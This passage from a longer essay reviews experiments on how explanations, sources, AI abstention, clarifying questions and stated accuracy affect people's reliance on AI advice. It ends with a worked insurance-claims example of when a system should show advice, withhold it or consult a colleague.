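Suppose a design makes people accept an extra tenth of all the advice that conflicts with their own answer, whether it is right or wrong. On a two-option task, the effect is:

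change in accuracy = extra share accepted × (machine's accuracy − person's accuracy)

If Anna, who is right 70% of the time, accepted an extra tenth of a machine's advice, whether or not it was right, her accuracy would rise by 1 percentage point with a machine that is right 80% of the time and by 2.5 points with one that is right 95% of the time. It would fall by 1 point with a machine that is right 60% of the time. If she instead accepted an extra tenth of the right advice and no more of the wrong advice, she would gain with all three machines. Designs that raise acceptance are therefore useful only where the machine is more accurate than the person, while designs that help people tell right advice from wrong are useful everywhere.

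### Explanations that raise agreement

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* separates these effects clearly. In it, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Three car experts had decided the right answers. The researchers selected the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them, and randomly assigned participants to see different amounts of detail:

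| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict, plus one from the photographs and one from the specifications | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts, each with an explanation | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

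People who saw the most detail were 5 points more accurate than those who saw the least. But they agreed more often with both right and wrong verdicts, and the gap between the two rates barely changed, from 12 points to 13. They did better because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Agreeing every time would have made them 75% accurate, so raising acceptance was a reasonable aim here, but the same display would be harmful with an AI less accurate than its users.

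Showing people that the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict raised agreement with the AI from 71% to 80% when it was right, and from 62.5% to 75% when it was wrong. When the separate verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. The researchers had kept the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts matched, so a match was no sign that the AI was right. Participants had no way of knowing this, and in many real systems a match would be a good sign. But both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

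The explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict but added no new facts about the car, since buyers could already see details such as its low mileage. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also cites work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which showing people how a model made its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors. Participants may have focused on the model's reasoning and looked less closely at the case.

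### Evidence that makes errors easy to find

Explanations are more useful when they help people check the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no or two-option questions, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and the search tool Perplexity. Half of the answers were right. Some came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither:

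| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 51.5% |

Most people in a pilot study had got these questions wrong, which is probably why participants who saw no explanations or sources found wrong answers more convincing than right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources helped people tell the two apart, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones. Even with sources, people were only slightly more accurate than if they had always agreed.

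Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and people opened at least one on only about a quarter of the questions that had them. Some participants wrote that the presence of sources made an answer more credible, which would be a bad reason to accept it if they hadn't read the sources. The sources in this experiment were also real and relevant, whereas a language model may cite pages that don't support its answer. Checking sources also took time; when the answer was wrong and had no explanation, adding them raised the average time per question from 53 seconds to 83.

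An explanation can also show that its answer is wrong. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but the explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those questions may have been easier in other ways. Still, 70% is a high rate of agreement with answers that readers could refute from the text on the screen.

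People look at evidence more often when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people checked eight factual claims with an AI that was right on half of them. They could open two pieces of evidence for each claim on the same screen, and 64% opened both for every claim. They used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Adding an explanation of the verdict, or of the AI's uncertainty, did not detectably change either rate. People who saw an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence, perhaps because they thought the explanation was enough.

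Everyone in this experiment had access to the evidence, so the results can't show how much of the 37-point gap the evidence caused. Participants had no information about who had written the evidence, but some still found it more credible when it included statistics. A persuasive but inaccurate system could exploit that tendency.

Even a correct source may leave much of the checking to the user. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, tested a search method on 1,406 pages of banks' annual reports. The method ranked the right page first for 13 of 18 figures and in the top three for all 18. An accountant would still have to confirm that each figure comes from the right row, year and unit. A link to the exact table cell would save more work than a link to a 300-page report, and would make errors easier to spot.

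### Withholding some of the advice

A system can also improve its advice by abstaining when it is likely to be wrong. Whether this improves decisions depends partly on how people react to the advice they still receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this reaction in a preregistered experiment with 455 people, after excluding 145 others who failed checks.

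Participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or managing debt. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were equally good and clearly better than the rest. Participants chose an option, saw advice written with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and could then change their choice. The advice always recommended one of the two best options, and participants never learned whether they had chosen well.

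The researchers randomly assigned people to an AI that always gave advice or one that sometimes abstained. Between the third and sixth decisions, the second AI twice displayed only "No advice available." On the last two decisions, both AIs gave advice, and it always differed from the participant's first choice. The main measure was how often people switched to it:

| Participants | AI that always advised | AI that sometimes abstained | Difference |
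|---|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| 340 others | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant (p = 0.016 after allowing for other factors), but the fall among the 340 others could be due to chance. In this sample the two changes would almost exactly cancel out, so a bank that looked only at the average would conclude that abstention had no effect.

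Abstention seems to have preserved self-rated experts' willingness to take advice rather than increasing it. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance of the AI's advice was similar in both conditions before the AI first abstained. Afterwards it was 67% with the AI that sometimes abstained and 41% with the one that always advised, mostly because acceptance had fallen in the second group. How skilled people thought they were predicted their reactions, but the accuracy of their first answers did not.

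Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people who trust their own judgment find it tiring to keep comparing it with advice, and that a break reduces this burden. On a five-point scale, self-rated experts reported a burden of 2.64 with constant advice and 2.14 with some abstention, while the others reported 2.81 in both conditions. Burden may explain part of the 15-point difference in experts' acceptance, but the experiment leaves most of it unexplained. The researchers estimate that lower burden raised experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2). They also find almost no remaining effect after accounting for burden, but that estimate combines experts with everyone else, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

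The comparison may also overstate the benefit of abstention. Where one AI abstained, the other recommended the second of the two best options, even to people who had already chosen the first. Confident participants may have grown tired of advice to swap a good choice for an equally good one. The researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but with only 115 experts across both conditions, they could have missed such an effect.

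Most importantly, the AI abstained at random, although participants read that it would advise when its input was likely to be beneficial. The experiment therefore measures how people react to a system that sometimes withholds advice, but it doesn't measure the benefit of withholding bad advice. It also included no wrong advice, so it can't show whether the experts who accepted more advice would have accepted more errors. If an expert is right 85% of the time and a machine 80%, accepting 15 percentage points more of the machine's conflicting advice, whatever its quality, would lower the expert's accuracy by about 0.75 points.

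### First answers, accuracy figures and clarifying questions

A common way to reduce over-reliance is to require people to give their own answer before they see the machine's. The experiments on the order of work showed that this can protect people from bad advice but also make them less willing to use a machine that is better than they are. It makes most sense where the person is about as accurate as the machine or better. Huang and colleagues propose a procedure in which accountants record their own estimate, see the AI's answer with its sources, check it and write down their conclusion. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves accountants' judgments. The researchers warn that the checks could become a ritual, take time from other work or strengthen an accountant's attachment to a mistaken first estimate.

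A first answer also records what a person would have decided alone, which is useful even if giving that answer has no effect on them. Without this record, an organisation can't find out where its staff do better than the machine.

Stating a machine's accuracy is easier to defend than simply trying to raise acceptance, because the figure can justify either more or less reliance. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Accuracy information made people use all three more, and they used the more accurate sources most. They also expected the combined systems to be the most accurate, but did not use advice from those systems more. Earlier experiments found anything from a large improvement in judging fake hotel reviews to almost none in estimating ages from faces, so stating a figure doesn't reliably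 correct how much weight people give the advice, and a single figure can't show which answers are wrong.

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to check the machine's advice, but it helps only if they can check it. Payment improved results in the film studies, where some participants could remember or work out the answer, but made no significant difference among the radiologists, who could not easily separate the AI's evidence from their own.

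Clarifying questions help a chatbot give a more suitable answer, but they may not be harmless. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as planning a trip or choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then read three plans that language models had prepared in advance. Two of the three broke one of the stated requirements.

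| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Acceptance of correct and faulty plans rose by similar amounts, so the questions mainly changed response bias. Part of the increase was justified, because plans in the group with questions matched people's preferences, while plans in the other group used preferences chosen at random. But a plan can match someone's preferences and still fail to meet their requirements. Someone who needed a lock fitted within a week, and told the chatbot they would fit it themselves, might get a suitable lock that took two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of faulty plans when the fault was in a part the questions had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They may have assumed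 that the chatbot had handled anything it had asked about.

Many other measures are based on the belief that people use machines too little. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion in *Interaction Context is Key*. On average, the measures reduced aversion by 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, reducing it by 0.55. The researchers recommend further tests of telling people how many others found an algorithm useful and of describing the task as more objective.

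These measures could correct real underweighting, but they would also increase the use of a bad algorithm. An algorithm's popularity is at best indirect evidence that it is accurate, and describing a task as objective doesn't make the machine better at it. The average effect of 0.23 therefore shows that researchers can reduce aversion, but not how much more accurate people become.

The same question applies to *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), which reports five experiments on financial and health advice with 1,167 people. Participants used algorithms more when these were labeled as able to learn. Once the advice was accurate enough, its use rose more with the label than without it. This is encouraging, but such a label is a poor substitute for evidence that a system has improved. Ochmann, Zilker and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Information and Incentive Interventions on the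 Adoption of Algorithms*, also start from the need to get reluctant human resources staff to use algorithms. Whether that is the right goal depends on how well a particular algorithm chooses people and whether its mistakes fall unfairly on some of them.

### What a model and a workflow would need

A machine's stated confidence has to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. But the confidence levels can be coarse. In the August 2026 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky report a fact-checking experiment in which people did about as well with three levels of confidence as with exact percentages.

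The system also needs an estimate of where the user is likely to do better than the model, which the model's low confidence alone can't provide. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as copying the model (73.3%). But they did better than the model when its estimate was between about 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. When the estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time.

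In the second stage, the best arrangement let the model judge the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest. Showing people the model's probability for those remaining statements made no detectable difference, so the system could have withheld it with little loss. The best division between people and the model also changes as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, people should judge far fewer statements, and that involving people at all would be only negligibly better than using the model alone. These estimates are for the average participant, so a specialist might still help.

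Users need to know which information the machine has already used. Otherwise they may count the same evidence twice, as Dana did with the shadow on the X-ray. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this mistake correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, and include it in a general theory of when AI assistance improves or harms decisions. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, giving people a list of the algorithm's inputs made their forecasts more accurate. A medical system could state that its estimate already includes the shadow but not the patient's history. That would be more useful to Dana than an argument for its conclusion.

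Evidence has to be easy to check, so users should see the exact passage, calculation or measurement that would reveal an error. In the clarifying-question experiment, for example, the chatbot could have listed each requirement next to the part of the plan meant to meet it. Users would easily notice a one-week deadline beside a two-week delivery time, though the experiment didn't test such a display.

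Finally, someone has to find out which answers were right. An organisation could have experts re-examine a random sample of cases, including ones where the person and the machine agreed. Checking only the disagreements would miss the errors they share. The organisation would also have to repeat this review when the model changes, because the old model's errors may be a poor guide to the new one's.

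### Advise, abstain or ask a colleague?

Suppose Ines decides whether an insurer should pay claims. After she records her own answer, a system takes one of three actions. It can show her the machine's answer or let her answer stand. It can also keep the machine's answer hidden and, if the two answers differ, ask her colleague Jonas to judge the claim without seeing either.

The insurer has checked enough past claims to sort new ones into three types. On familiar claims, the machine is right 95% of the time and Ines 80%. On claims where Ines has spoken to the claimant and the machine has only the form, the machine is right 60% of the time and Ines 85%. On ambiguous claims, both are right 75% of the time. Jonas is right 80% of the time on all three types. Errors by Ines, Jonas and the machine are independent.

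How useful the advice is also depends on what Ines does with it. When it conflicts with her answer, suppose she accepts 90% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice on familiar claims. After a conversation with the claimant, she accepts 40% and 30%, and on ambiguous claims 60% and 40%. The formula for final accuracy then gives:

| Type of claim | Show the advice | Abstain | Ask Jonas about disagreements | Jonas's judgments per 100 claims |
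|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 94.3% | 80% | 94.4% | 23 |
| Ines has spoken to the claimant | 78.4% | 85% | 85.4% | 43 |
| Ambiguous | 78.8% | 75% | 86.3% | 37.5 |

The insurer decides to consult Jonas when his judgments would prevent at least one error in every ten. On familiar claims, 23 judgments would prevent only about 0.1 errors compared with showing the advice, so the system shows the advice. On claims where Ines has spoken to the claimant, the advice would make her less accurate and consulting Jonas would help very little, so the system abstains. On ambiguous claims, 37.5 judgments would prevent 7.5 errors, or one for every five judgments, so the system requests Jonas's judgment.

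If 60 of every 100 claims are familiar and 20 are of each of the other two types, this rule gets 90.8% of them right. Always showing the advice would get 88.0% right, and the machine alone would get 84%. Asking Jonas about every disagreement would get 91.0% right, but he would have to judge 30 claims per 100 instead of 7.5.

The insurer could also let the machine decide familiar claims alone. The machine would be right on 95% of them, slightly more than Ines gets right with its advice, and she would have more time for the rest. Keeping her involved in the familiar claims would need another justification, such as a law that requires a human decision.

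### What could go wrong with the rule?

The case for asking Jonas depends heavily on assuming that errors are independent. If ambiguous claims are also hard for him, he might be right on far fewer of the disputed ones. His time meets the insurer's standard only if he is right on at least 70% of them. The tie-breakers in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets were right on only about 62%. At that rate, it would take more than 50 of his judgments to prevent one error, and the system should show Ines the advice instead.

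The system also has to identify the type of claim. A machine that has only the form may not detect when Ines has learned something important on the phone. If it treated such claims as familiar and answered with high confidence, and she accepted its advice as readily as she usually does on familiar claims, her accuracy would fall from 85% to 69%. The simplest remedy here is to ask her whether she has information that isn't on the form.

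Estimates for one person are also rough. After 50 checked claims of one type, the insurer would know Ines's accuracy only to within about 10 percentage points. That is enough to see that after a phone call she does much better than the machine, but not to choose between a person and a machine of similar accuracy. A new employee has no record, so the insurer would have to start with the average for similar staff.

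Keeping such records might change how people behave. Almog's freelancers accepted less advice when an evaluator could see how often they did so, and Ines might do the same if the insurer used her record to decide her pay. The abstentions might also make her accept less advice on familiar claims. Suppose her acceptance of both right and wrong advice on those claims fell by 5 points, roughly the fall among people with lower self-rated expertise in the abstention experiment. She would then give about 0.45 fewer right answers per 100 claims. Abstaining gains about 1.3, so it would still be worthwhile.

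There are strong objections to making abstention compulsory. Ines is responsible for the decision, so the insurer arguably has no business hiding information from her. She may have a good reason to want the machine's answer, for example because a claim resembles one it handled well last month. Hiding its weaker answers could also mislead her about how good it is, since she would mostly see it on the claims it does best. The system could instead withhold these answers by default and let her open them with a click. Even if she opened all 20 answers it withholds in every 100 claims, and followed her usual habits, she would lose only 1.3 right answers.

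It is harder to decide who should set the rule's priorities. The calculation counts all errors equally, but wrongly refusing to pay for someone's burned-down house does far more harm than wrongly paying for a stolen bicycle. The insurer might prefer wrong refusals to wrong payments, while its customers would not. If the rule gave more weight to wrong refusals, it would send more proposed refusals to Jonas, including some on familiar claims. The records of who was right don't show how much more weight those errors should get, so the insurer should at least tell Ines and its customers what weight it has chosen.
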